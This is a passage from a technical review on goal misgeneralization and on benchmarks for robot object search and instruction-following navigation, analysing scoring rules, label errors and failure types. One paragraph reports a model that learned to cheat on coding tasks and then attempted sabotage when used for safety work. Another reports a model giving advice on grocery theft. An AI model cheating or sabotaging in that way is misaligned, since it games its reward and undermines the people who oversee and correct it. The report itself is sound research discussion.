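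The full model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably matters less overall than it does in this example.

The values also show that an agent need not have a single goal. The robot in the second row usually goes to the door and otherwise to the sign. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) report that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that their choice was often inexplicable. They suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues each time. Brown and Young found choices more predictable. They fitted scores to some pairs of objects, and these scores correctly predicted the more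 frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs. Even so, if an observer moves the bowl of apples once and the robot goes to the stairway, it may still go to the apples next time.

### Searching for the levels that separate the goals

The obvious remedy is to train on cases in which the candidate goals lead to different places. Designers cannot always think of these cases, and if they occur by chance they may be too rare to matter. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose that an automatic adversary should look for them. The adversary does not need to know what the proxy is. It chooses training levels by their regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than the best possible agent would get in the same level. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, with expected reward $V(\pi;\theta)$, the regret is

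$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner can score almost perfectly in a game where finding the cheese is worth 1 point. In 99% of the training levels the cheese is in the corner, so the mouse's regret, the number of points it falls short of the best possible score, is 0. In the other 1% it misses the cheese and its regret is 1, so its average regret is only 0.01. Ordinary training is meant to maximize the average score but always stops a little short, so it may well produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if training can end anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy is at most $\varepsilon$, then training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. Whether it does depends on the learner's biases, which the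 proof does not cover.

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst level is as good as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}G(\pi;\theta)$$

The mouse that runs to the corner has a worst-case regret of 1, no matter how rare the levels with cheese elsewhere are. The adversary keeps presenting those levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese and its regret in them falls. If the agent can see the whole level, a perfect policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and in any mixture of levels it meets later.

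An adversary that looked only for low rewards would not work as well, because it could choose mazes in which walls surround the cheese. Every agent scores zero in such a maze, so there is nothing to learn. Regret is also zero there, so an adversary that looks for high regret ignores these mazes.

The practical versions of this method keep a store of levels with high estimated regret. They alternate between sampling new levels as candidates for the store and training the agent on levels already in it. A more advanced version also randomly changes stored levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training in three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third had keys and chests. They varied the share of levels where the goals called for different behavior from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

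With the cheese in a corner, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%. With the dish, 1% was enough even for ordinary training. The most advanced method worked in all three worlds even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals, but to do so it needed a program that calculated the best possible score for each level.

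Without such a program, the method has to estimate the best possible score in a level, and it uses the highest score the agent has achieved there. This failed in the world with keys and chests, where the most advanced method did worse than ordinary training. An agent that wastes time on keys rarely gets a high score when there are few chests, so the estimated best score is too low and the regret seems small. The adversary then overlooks the levels from which the agent most needs to learn.

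The adversary also cannot store a level that it never encounters. When none of the sampled levels separated the goals, the method worked only if its random changes could create a level that did, for example by moving the cheese. For the office robot, the simulator would have to be able to hang an exit sign over the wrong door. If every simulated building has its sign over the nearest way out, the adversary cannot find a level that separates the goals, and designers would need another approach, such as letting the agent ask for help.

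The guarantee is also weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level, as is usual for a robot in an unfamiliar building. Some regret may then be unavoidable in the hardest buildings, and the method does not train the robot to get below that amount of regret in easier ones.

Finally, the reward has to be correct in the rare levels too. If a simulated robot reaches a roof terrace, someone needs to have decided beforehand whether that counts as finding the exit. Minimax regret training can reveal such cases, but the designer still has to define "exit".

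### From toy agents to pretrained models

These experiments may be weak evidence about modern robots. The agent in CoinRun began with random weights and had never seen a coin outside the game, so it is not surprising that it didn't learn how coins related to its score. A robot that starts from a VLM already connects the word "exit" with pictures of doors, signs and stairways. Many of the experiments also used training levels that the researchers had designed to produce the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that such examples reveal little about how often the failure happens in practice. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, because other researchers had built it for a different purpose.

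But developers also train pretrained models further on narrow data. In terms of Bayes' rule, pretraining changes the starting odds, perhaps by a lot, but demonstrations in one-door shops still do not favour one reading of "exit" over another. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a test of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten worked sums, each with exactly two unknown numbers, to show that it should ask for each unknown before answering. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it often asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" Gopher surely had enough general knowledge to avoid this, and its instructions said to answer once it had all the values. But every example had included a question, and it apparently learned that asking one was part of the task.

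Narrow training can also change a model's behavior far beyond the trained task, even when the model has been pretrained. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans described a model that Anthropic trained in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model also misbehaved more generally, and attempted sabotage when researchers used it for safety work on real code. This is not a clean case of goal misgeneralization, because the training rewarded the cheating.

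It is often hard to establish what training rewarded in a pretrained model, whereas in CoinRun anyone can look up what earned points. *Goal Misgeneralization* discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative even when the answer could cause harm, because it had seen few harmful requests. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of this one.

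The two-stage experiments by Brown and Young provide some support for both sides. If values from early training persist and leave less room for new ones, a robot that already had the concept of an exit might pick up fewer proxies from the shops. But their agents had practised going to objects in both stages, whereas a VLM has only learned to connect words with pictures. It may have the concept of an exit and still have to learn from the demonstrations to go to the exit rather than the sign. Tests of pretrained robot arms provide more direct evidence on this than any maze experiment.

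## Can agents find kinds of objects they were never trained to look for?

Someone will eventually ask a household robot for a kind of object it was never trained to find. Researchers study this mainly through object-goal navigation, or ObjectNav. They place an agent in a building it has never entered, give it the name of a category, such as "bed", and have it search for any bed and stop there. Most tests use simulators built from 3D scans of real homes, where researchers can run thousands of searches and look up where every bed is. These tests depend on people having labelled the beds correctly, which they often failed to do.

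### Scoring a search

*HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up. The agent can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees, tilt its camera or stop, and it can take up to 500 actions. If its goal is a bed, it must stop close to one of the viewpoints marked near a bed, and walking past one without stopping doesn't count.

How close the robot must get to the object is a matter of convention. *RTNav* (2026) lists limits of 0.10 m and 0.20 m for two versions of a popular test with six categories, and 0.25 m for the test by Yokoyama and colleagues. The limit has a large effect on the success rate. *SuperNav* (2026) scored one version of its system on the same 120 searches with two limits, and the system succeeded in 35.0% of them at 0.25 m and 54.2% at 1 m.

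The success rate (SR) is the share of searches that succeed. A second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), also takes account of detours:

$$\text{SR}=\frac{s_1+\dots+s_N}{N},\qquad \text{SPL}=\frac{s_1q_1+\dots+s_Nq_N}{N},\qquad q_i=\min\left(1,\frac{d_i}{a_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of searches, and $s_i$ is 1 if search $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The factor $q_i$ compares the length of the shortest route from the start to the object, $d_i$, with the distance the agent travelled, $a_i$. Suppose a robot searches for a cup four times, and the shortest route is always 6 m. It reaches the cup after 6 m, 12 m and 24 m in the first three searches, and in the fourth it passes the cup without stopping. Its success rate is 75%, but its SPL is $(1+0.5+0.25+0)/4\approx 44\%$.

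SPL is a harsh measure for a search, because only an agent that already knows where the cup is could take the shortest route. *STOPWATCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore also compares each path with that of an expert program that has to explore too, which raises its own system's score for unfamiliar goals from 36.5% to 50.7%. *Nav-R²* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a home may contain several suitable objects in different places, but SPL compares every path with the same reference route. The success rate avoids both problems and better measures whether an agent found the right kind of object.

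### Familiar words, near-synonyms and unfamiliar words

Earlier tests on scanned homes used 6 or 21 object categories, and agents practised on all of them. Yokoyama and colleagues built a test with 379 categories in 181 scanned environments. Agents train on 280 categories in 145 environments, and researchers test the agents in the other 36 environments.

To measure how unfamiliar a test word is, Yokoyama and colleagues used SentenceBERT, a network that turns a phrase into a list of numbers. They compared each test word $w$ with every word $v$ in the training set $T$ and kept the highest similarity,

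$$m(w)=\max_{v\in T}\cos\big(e(w),e(v)\big),$$

where $e(w)$ is the list of numbers for $w$. New words with a value above about 0.68 went into a set of near-synonyms, and the rest into a set of unfamiliar words.

| Test set | Number of categories | Highest similarity to a training word |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words | 79 | 1.00 |
| Near-synonyms | 50 | 0.68 to 0.96 |
| Unfamiliar words | 49 | 0.45 to 0.68 |

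An agent trained on "couch" may have to find a "sofa" in the second set. All three sets use new buildings and new objects, so even the familiar words test whether an agent recognizes new instances. The sets differ in how new their categories are.

However, the measure compares words, and similar words can name very different things. Yin and Ma (2026) note in *EffiNav* that the goals include both "table lamp" and "lamp table". Most of these agents also use encoders trained on internet data, so the unfamiliar words are new to them only as navigation goals.

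Yin and Ma also found that the goals in this test tend to be nearby. The shortest route to an unfamiliar goal averages 5.8 m, compared with 7.6 m in the six-category test, and objects within 3 m are often visible from the agent's starting point. A low score is therefore more likely to reflect trouble with recognition than it would be in a test with longer searches.

### The cost of a fixed list of goals

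Yokoyama and colleagues trained an agent called DAgRL on the 280 categories, first by imitating an expert program and then by reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues ran it under the official scoring rules, it found 44.8% of the familiar goals and 21.0% of the unfamiliar ones.

The unfamiliar objects seem about as hard to find as the familiar ones. Liu and colleagues also ran VLFM, the robot with a separate detector and a map, which was not trained to navigate to any list of categories. It found 40.0% of the familiar goals and 39.0% of the unfamiliar ones. DAgRL's training gave it a small advantage over VLFM on the familiar goals and a large disadvantage on the unfamiliar ones.

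In the original study, DAgRL scored 41.3% on familiar words, 29.4% on near-synonyms and 18.3% on unfamiliar words. Yokoyama and colleagues compared the types of failure across these three groups. Failures where the agent saw the object but ignored it rose from 2.6% to 8.6% to 16.8%, and failures where it reached the object but left and stopped somewhere else rose from 2.2% to 11.4% to 17.8%. Failures to see the object at all stayed between 16.8% and 20.5%. The agent explored unfamiliar buildings about as well for a new word as for an old one, but it often did not react when it found the object.

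Yokoyama and colleagues then combined DAgRL with an open-vocabulary detector, which accepts any phrase. DAgRL explored until the detector found the object, and another policy drove the agent there. This raised success on unfamiliar words from 18.3% to 37.1% and lowered it on familiar ones by about three points. The detector had learned from far more kinds of objects than DAgRL had, possibly including some in the test.

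### Claims that the gap has closed

Zemskova and colleagues report that their policy, which receives an outline of the target in each image, found 43.6% of familiar goals and 44.7% of unfamiliar ones. Without the outline, the same kind of policy found 42.5% of the familiar goals but only 20.2% of the unfamiliar ones. So the policy alone generalized no better than DAgRL, and nearly all the improvement on new categories came from the separate model that draws the outlines.

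That model also needed a good deal of adjustment. With its original settings, the policy found 28.8% of the unfamiliar goals. Zemskova and colleagues then set separate confidence thresholds for different categories, for example rejecting dishwashers below 0.4 but accepting books from 0.01, and removed redundant labels such as "carpet" alongside "rug". These changes raised success to 35.6%, and further training with the imperfect outlines raised it to 44.7%. With perfect outlines, the policy found 69.3%. Tuning a threshold for a category requires knowing in advance that people will ask for it. For other categories, Zemskova and colleagues recommend a general threshold of 0.3.

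Xiang and colleagues reported scores that varied even less for a fine-tuned VLM, with 45.6% on familiar words, 45.9% on near-synonyms and 44.0% on unfamiliar words. When Liu and colleagues ran the released model, it scored 39.6% on familiar words and 27.4% on unfamiliar ones. Xiang and colleagues had counted stops within 1 m of the object as successes, which may explain part of the difference. If the model stops less precisely beside objects it was not trained to find, a generous limit would hide that weakness.

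More recent models have a smaller gap. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) gives success rates of 57.7%, 60.1% and 53.1% on the three sets for a model with four billion parameters. LightNav-0, another navigation model from 2026, scored 52.0% on familiar goals and 47.5% on unfamiliar ones when Liu and colleagues tested it. Yin and Ma's system, which uses an off-the-shelf VLM with no navigation training, found 63.0% of the unfamiliar goals, though the robot's camera and the rule for stopping were different. A good trained agent's success rate now falls by about five points on new categories, rather than 24, but agents still fail in a large share of searches.

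### Near the goal without stopping

To find out which ability these agents lack, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small VLM to imitate an expert and tested it on all 3,000 searches for unfamiliar goals. It came within 0.25 m of an accepted viewpoint at some point in 76% of the searches but succeeded in only 52%.

They then trained the same VLM again, but let it read a short text before each action. The text correctly listed the kinds of objects in view and gave the distance to the goal. On the same searches, success rose to 89%.

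| Outcome of the search | Images only | Images and correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Came within 0.25 m and stopped there | 1,569 | 2,679 |
| Came within 0.25 m but stopped elsewhere | 183 | 0 |
| Came within 0.25 m but never stopped | 536 | 139 |
| Never came within 0.25 m and stopped elsewhere | 507 | 0 |
| Never came within 0.25 m and never stopped | 205 | 182 |

Half of the first agent's 1,431 failures happened after it had reached the goal. In another 35%, it stopped in the wrong place before reaching the goal. Only 14% were searches in which it neither reached the goal nor stopped at something else. The correct text also increased the share of searches that came near the goal, from 76% to 94%, because an agent that does not stop too early has more time to look.

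In one search that Liu and colleagues examined, LightNav-0 had its target, a flower vase, in view after 40 actions, when it was less than 0.25 m from an accepted viewpoint. It turned away and eventually stopped 7.4 m from the vase, after 280 actions. Coming within 0.25 m of a viewpoint does not guarantee that an agent saw the target in other searches, since it could have been facing the other way.

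### Why demonstrations teach searching better than stopping

The expert program searches the same way for every goal. It goes to the edge of the area it has seen, looks around, and repeats this until the goal comes into view. An agent that imitates these moves can use them for any word, including one that was not in its training.

Stopping is different because it depends on what the goal word means. Each demonstration contains a single stop, and the goal is always one of the training categories. Liu and colleagues used 3.1 million demonstrations for their full system, with about 252 million images in total, or roughly 80 per demonstration. An agent that copied every action except the stop would match the expert about 99% of the time but never succeed. And if no demonstration has a vase as its goal, copying the demonstrations doesn't require the agent to use what the VLM has learned about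 vases.

### Writing down what is in view

Liu and colleagues addressed this by giving the agent such a text at every step. In a new building nobody can supply the correct text, so the researchers trained a second model to generate it. This perception model takes recent images and lists up to 16 kinds of objects in view. It also outputs whether the goal is among them and, if so, its approximate distance, such as "0.5-1m". The policy uses the text and the images to choose the next action.

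The labels in the scanned homes provided a correct text for every training image without extra work. The perception model therefore learned about the goal from all 80 or so images in a demonstration instead of from one stop. It also learned to name many objects that never served as goals in training. These may have included some of the unfamiliar goals, which the system would then have learned to name without practising looking for them.

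The system found 53.9% of the unfamiliar goals under the official rules, 6.4 points more than LightNav-0. Liu and colleagues compared several versions of it, using corrected labels and leaving out searches with faulty ones. These were the success rates:

| Version | Familiar goals | Unfamiliar goals |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| One model writes the text and then acts | 64.4% | 50.7% |
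| Separate model writes only the distance | 73.4% | 60.1% |
| Separate model writes only the objects in view | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| Separate model writes both | 77.6% | 69.6% |

Having one model do both jobs was worse than having no text at all, perhaps partly because the combined model detected only 70.0% of visible goals, compared with 77.9% for the separate perception model. The list of objects brought most of the benefit, and the distance helped with unfamiliar goals only when the agent also had the list. Overall, the remedy added 6 points for unfamiliar goals. Correct text would add much more, since the same policy reached 91.6% with it.

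### The mistakes that remain

To find the source of the 22-point gap, Liu and colleagues corrected the perception model's text in two steps. Correcting only the distance, in cases where the model had rightly reported the goal, raised success from 69.6% to 78.6%. Correcting the list of objects as well raised it to 91.6%. The expert program that the agent learned from succeeded in 96% of these searches, so the agent searches almost as well as the expert when it gets an accurate description of what is in view.

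Of the system's 703 failures, 241 occurred because it reported a goal that was not in view and stopped, 183 because it underestimated the distance to a visible goal, and 62 because it overlooked a goal it had reached. In one search for a book, it reported a book within half a metre and stopped 13.2 m from the nearest one, although LightNav-0 had found the book after 36 actions. *MarvisNav* (2026), which describes a navigation system without task-specific training, also identifies false alarms as a major remaining problem.

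The system most often overlooked small or thin things such as hangers, bottles and books, and rarely missed beds or couches. The problem is partly visual perception, so Liu and colleagues tried stronger general models for that step, without training them for the task. They kept the same policy and supplied the correct distance to the goal, so the comparison tests only how well each model recognizes objects.

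| Perceiver | Visible goals it reported | Accuracy of its object lists (F1) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained for the task | 83.2% | 48.6 | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7% | 57.8 | 72.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% | 58.6 | 81.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' perception model | 77.9% | 71.3 | 78.6% |

F1 falls both when a model leaves objects out and when it lists objects that are absent from the labels. GPT-6 Astra detected almost every goal, including small ones, and improved on the specially trained model by 2.8 points. Qwen3-VL-4B and GPT-6 Luna also detected more goals than the trained model but led to fewer successes, because they listed too many things that were not there. Astra was slower than the trained model, taking at least nine seconds per step compared with one.

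### A wrong goal or an unrecognized one?

An agent that walks past a vase may have learned to pursue something else, or may be looking for a vase but fail to recognize it. The agent in CoinRun also ran past its coin, but it was heading for the end of the level. The agent that passes the vase mostly keeps searching. In 741 of the first agent's 1,431 failures, it was still going when its 500 actions ran out, as we would expect if it had not noticed the vase.

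The corrected texts are stronger evidence, because they raised the policy's success from 69.6% to 91.6% without any change to the policy itself. A stronger perceiver also helped without retraining the policy. If the policy had learned the wrong goal, accurate descriptions of the room would not have helped much. Most of these failures are therefore capability failures, specifically failures of recognition.

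The evidence is weaker for agents that work from images alone. Liu and colleagues' first agent stopped in the wrong place in 690 searches, but the counts do not show what it stopped at. If it usually stopped at couches and other objects it was trained to find, it would have learned a wrong goal after all. A researcher could check this by adding a couch to some of the buildings and seeing whether the agent then stops there when asked to find a vase.

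Dividing the work between two models also moves the concept of a vase from the policy to the perceiver. If the perceiver misclassifies an object, the policy will competently steer the agent to the wrong thing. Many failures of Yin and Ma's system looked like this, such as when it mistook an ordinary lamp for a table lamp or a kitchen cabinet for a bathroom cabinet. In the notation used for exits, $L(x)$ and $S(x)$ differ for that cabinet. An observer would see the same behaviour as in goal misgeneralization, but the mistake is easier to locate because the perceiver's output shows which object it identified as the goal.

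Yin and Ma also count it as a failure when the system confuses a desk chair with a regular chair. Many people who ask for a chair would be happy with a desk chair, so this is less clearly a mistake.

### Who decides what counts as an instance?

In these tests, an agent's success depends on how annotators labelled the scans. The annotators named objects without a common list, so the same kind of object has different names in different homes. Under the official rules for the 379-category test, a stop counts only if the object's label matches the goal. An agent that has to find a couch can stop in front of one and fail because an annotator called it a "sofa".

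Liu and colleagues merged 2,408 labels into 540 classes and accepted any object in the right class. They also compared the images with the labels and found that some objects were unlabeled and others mislabeled. They removed the affected searches, which were 23% of those for unfamiliar goals (leaving 2,309 of 3,000) and 35% of those for familiar goals.

| Agent | Familiar, official | Unfamiliar, official | Familiar, corrected | Unfamiliar, corrected |
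|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgRL | 44.8% | 21.0% | 60.7% | 26.0% |
| VLFM | 40.0% | 39.0% | 53.6% | 52.8% |
| LightNav-0 | 52.0% | 47.5% | 67.4% | 60.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' system | 60.4% | 53.9% | 77.6% | 69.6% |
| The same policy with correct text | 79.6% | 72.6% | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The correction raised every score in the table. Good agents gained the most because they make more valid stops that the official rules could reject. DAgRL's disadvantage on unfamiliar words grew from 24 points to 35, so the faulty labels had made its training look less harmful than it was. With the correct text, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar goals almost disappears.

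The expert program that produced the demonstrations succeeded in 72% of the searches for unfamiliar goals under the official rules and in 96% after the correction. It was bound to do well after the correction, because it chooses its destinations using the merged classes and Liu and colleagues scored it by those same classes. The 96% is therefore not proof that the corrected labels are right. The difference shows how far the two sets of labels disagree, so even an excellent agent could expect an official score of only about 72% unless it learned the annotators' habits.

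Few people would dispute merging the labels "couch" and "sofa", but other cases are harder. Zemskova and colleagues treated "rug" and "carpet" as the same thing, though someone who wants a rug by the bed may not be satisfied with a fitted carpet. People disagree about borderline members of a category, and one team's list of 540 classes cannot represent all their views.

Labelling problems also affect older, simpler tests. *MarvisNav* reports a manual check of all 1,000 searches in the newer version of the six-category test, which found 52 with faults such as missing geometry, wrong labels or no reachable target. *FOM-Nav* (2025) found that the older version and the 21-category test leave some correct objects unlabelled or file them under another category. In the newer version, some accepted viewpoints seem to be at the wrong height, so agents that had reached the object were scored as failures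 until the researchers measured only horizontal distance.

### Frontier models and people under the same rules

General models with a camera and a few movement commands now do well on these older tests. *Embodied Agents Take Control* ran 14 of them on 100 searches from each of three tests and told them that any instance counts. For each test, a different human volunteer did the same searches through the same interface. A search succeeded if the agent stopped within 1 m of an accepted viewpoint. Because of the faulty labels, a second score also gives credit for stopping farther away if the target was visible in one of the last three images. The table gives both scores, with the more generous one second.

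| | Six categories, older version | Six categories, newer version | 21 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 85% / 97% | 89% / 93% | 71% / 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% / 94% | 91% / 95% | 66% / 89% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74% / 90% | 89% / 96% | 62% / 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 92% | 88% / 92% | 69% / 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% / 93% | 87% / 91% | 63% / 85% |

The volunteers each believed they had succeeded in more than 95% of their searches. Under the original evaluation's limit of 0.1 m, their scores would have been 43%, 55% and 29%. It seems unlikely that people failed to recognize most of the beds and televisions in an ordinary home. They presumably stopped where a person naturally would instead of where the rules required.

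Giving credit when the target was visible raised the human score by 12 points in the older six-category test but only 4 in the newer one, which fits the finding in *FOM-Nav* that the newer labels are better. Claude Opus 5.5 got no credit under the first score when it stopped in front of an unlabelled television, 11.3 m from the nearest labelled one. In another home, it got no credit for stopping beside a kitchen island with the sink in view, because all the accepted viewpoints were on other sides of the island.

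The second score also has weaknesses. It gives credit to an agent that sees a bed across a hall and stops without approaching it. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in the test, judged whether the target was visible, although it did not know which agent had taken the images. It examined 953 stops and found the target in 699, found no target in 129 and was unsure about the other 125, which were still counted as failures. No person checked its decisions. The true success rates probably lie between the two scores.

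Claude Opus 5.5's 63 failures on the first score suggest that it rarely misunderstood the word. It went to the wrong kind of object in only five. The target was visible in 39, the model had not finished searching in 16, it could not have reached the goal in two, and the category was open to dispute in one. This analysis also relied on a model rather than human reviewers.

These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar goals than they appear from the scores, because the tests use only a few common household categories. The researchers also could not rule out that the companies had trained their models on these tests.

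Some test designers avoid arguments about labels by leaving out difficult words. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) describes a test limited to 83 categories that sound natural after "Find a" and that people can easily tell apart. The test excludes doors, windows, walls and floors as structural or ambiguous. An exit is usually a door, so even a perfect score would not show whether a robot could find an exit.

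## How well do agents follow descriptions and signs to a place?

Someone who knows a building can describe the way to the exit so that the robot doesn't have to search for it. In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), a robot follows such a description through an unfamiliar building. A description such as "the door past the kitchen" rules out most doors, but it also adds concepts the robot can get wrong, because the robot must recognize the kitchen and decide what counts as past it. When nobody is there to give directions, signs can provide some of the same information.

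### Directions written for a robot

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known test of this kind, Room-to-Room (R2R). It uses panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches, and 7,189 routes that average 10 m and mostly lead from one room to another. More than 400 online workers viewed the routes and wrote directions that would let a "smart robot" find the end. This produced 21,567 instructions, about three per route, averaging 29 words each.

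For one route out of an office, three workers began their directions with "Exit the office then turn left", "Go out of the room and take a left" and "Leave the office and take a left". Two gave the destination as office 359, and the third called it the first room on the left. An agent has to end up in the same place whichever version it gets. "Exit" is easier to interpret here than in "find the exit" because the instruction specifies what the robot should exit from.

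In the original test, the agent can stand only at the points where someone took a photograph, about 2.25 m apart. Choosing a neighbouring point teleports the agent there, so it can't bump into anything (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*). A later version, R2R-CE, moves the routes into continuous 3D models of the buildings. The agent goes forward 25 cm or turns 15 degrees at a time, and it can get stuck on furniture. It succeeds if it stops within 3 m of the end of the route, measured along the floor, after at most 500 moves.

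A success limit of 3 m is lenient near a doorway. If a route starts in a room and ends half a metre outside it, an agent can succeed by stopping two metres inside the doorway, without ever leaving the room.

### From 37% to 83%

*Embodied Agents Take Control* compares published results on R2R-CE with those of general models that received only a camera view and four moves:

| System | Year | Routes tested | Success |
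|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid, trained for navigation | 2024 | 1,839 | 37.4% |
| StreamVLN, trained for navigation | 2025 | 1,839 | 56.4% |
| OmniNav, trained for navigation | 2025 | 1,839 | 69.5% |
| Robostral Navigate, trained for navigation | 2026 | 1,839 | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 100 | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 100 | 82.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 100 | 83.0% |
| One human tester | 2026 | 100 | 94% |

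The general models' scores are averages of three runs over the same 100 routes. With so few routes, the standard error of an 83% success rate is about $\sqrt{0.83\times 0.17/100}\approx 3.8$ points, so the lead over Robostral Navigate could be partly luck. But the routes are hard enough that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on only 65% and 69% of them when the researchers put it inside two older navigation systems, which decide when the model looks and which options it chooses between.

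As with the object searches, the companies may have trained their models on R2R. This has become harder to rule out since the official test server, which kept its answers secret, closed in January 2026. According to *PoseVLN*, R2R's organizers now recommend a validation set, which researchers can download.

The newer *Navigent* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removes the doubt about sample size by testing an unmodified general model on all 1,839 routes. It reports a success rate of 84.0%, and 86.0% on RxR-CE, a related test with 3,669 routes. The system uses more than a single camera view, including depth measurements and its own position. GPT-6 also rewrote the system's prompts and movement checks after studying its runs on training routes, so some of its success may come from adapting to this type of task.

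### Eighteen failures

In one of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 18 of the 100 routes. *Embodied Agents Take Control* sorts these failures by their main cause:

| Main cause | Failures | Median distance from the goal at the end | Came within 3 m at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or wrong branch | 7 | 10.1 m | 1 |
| Right route, wrong stopping place | 5 | 3.6 m | 1 |
| Search that kept widening | 4 | 16.3 m | 3 |
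| Blocked movement | 2 | 7.9 m | 0 |

In 11 of the 18 runs (the first and third rows), the agent matched the instruction to the most conspicuous candidate at a branch and never reversed the choice. The correct alternative appeared in the agent's images in 14 of the 18 runs.

In one of these runs, in a palace museum, the instruction mentioned "glass info panes". The agent had no trouble moving, but it mistook the first glass display case it saw for the panes and walked along it. At the far end it faced the next doorway, where the carpet it should have followed continued. It turned back to the case and stopped there, 9.5 m from the goal, with 444 of its 500 moves unused.

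In another run, the agent recognized the right kind of object but searched for it along the wrong route. It followed a red carpet through six rooms, looking only ahead, although the goal was near the start. After 107 moves it wrote that it might have gone too far, but it kept going. It stopped beside a fire extinguisher 34 m away from the one in the instruction.

A third agent understood the route but could not complete it. It climbed the stairs, turned right as instructed and reached the open door of the correct room, where part of the 3D model blocked it. The interface reported every forward move as carried out, whether or not the agent had moved. The agent saw the same view from its 87th move to its 191st and then gave up. This is a capability failure, due in large part to the interface. Forward moves failed without an error message in 10 of the 18 runs, though this was the main cause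 of failure in only two.

In 15 of its 18 closing messages, the agent wrote that it could not confirm it had arrived, and in one it called part of the description "the weakest match". Yet it turned back in only three runs, too late to help. The researchers counted such doubts only for failed runs, so we don't know whether the agent expresses less doubt when it succeeds. If it does, it could use doubt as a signal to return to the last branch.

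Claude Opus 5.5 again made these diagnoses, and no human checked them. The blocked door is easy to confirm from repeated images, but deciding that an agent chose an object because it was conspicuous requires more interpretation. Three buildings account for 11 of the 18 failures, so the pattern may partly reflect museums with long rows of similar rooms.

### Checking whether the robot moved

Zhou and colleagues designed their system to catch two of these problems, blocked movement and walking past an entrance. After each small forward move, a program compares the robot's heading $\theta$ with how far it really moved across the floor, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. It splits the movement into a forward part and a sideways part:

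$$d_{\text{forward}}=\Delta x\cos\theta+\Delta z\sin\theta,\qquad d_{\text{side}}=-\Delta x\sin\theta+\Delta z\cos\theta$$

Suppose a robot facing along the $x$ axis, so that $\theta=0$, should move 25 cm. If it measures $\Delta x=2$ cm and $\Delta z=0$, it is probably stuck. If it measures $\Delta x=10$ cm and $\Delta z=20$ cm, it is sliding sideways along something. In either case, the program can cancel the remaining moves and run the model on a new image.

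For entrances, the model marks the openings it can see, and the program uses depth measurements to locate them in the building. If the robot leaves a nearby opening behind without dealing with it, the program interrupts and alerts the model. This could have helped the agent that followed the carpet. In the office, it would alert a robot about to walk past the glass door. But Zhou and colleagues let the model judge whether an opening is the one the speaker meant, so these checks would not correct an agent that mistook a display case for an information panel.

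Weaker models seem to have more trouble with movement than with words. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, a small open model with four billion parameters succeeded on 5% of routes when it had to choose individual moves. Its success rate rose to 43% when a separate network proposed places to walk to and the model only had to pick one. The same change made almost no difference to the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 88% when it could choose between both ways of moving and had a map that it built along the way.

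### The same task with a real robot

The researchers also ran 31 trials with a robot dog, using a version of Claude with the same kind of interface. They designed the trials to probe particular abilities, so the counts don't estimate a general success rate. The robot succeeded in all eight trials that required it to check a condition or report what it saw. For example, when told to go to a purple mouse pad if 1 + 1 is 3 and otherwise to some yellow tape, it went to the tape. It succeeded in three of the six trials with several stages and neither of the two that required counting.

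Five instructions told the robot to leave a room through the door and then go somewhere else. One run ended early because the camera failed. In the others, the robot headed for the right door and had problems only later. In one run, it turned too soon on the way to the cardboard cutout. In another, it reached the lift outside, but then turned about 11 degrees instead of 90 and set off in the wrong direction. The model couldn't detect the error because the interface reported the requested turn, not the actual one. These trials suggest that "exit through the door" is an easy concept for such a model when there is only one plausible door.

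The robot misidentified the object an instruction referred to more often when it had to remember things from earlier in the route. Asked to turn right after the second pillar, it lost count and turned after the third. In another trial, after turning round, it stopped at a cart with a monitor and reported the cart as the robot arm it was looking for.

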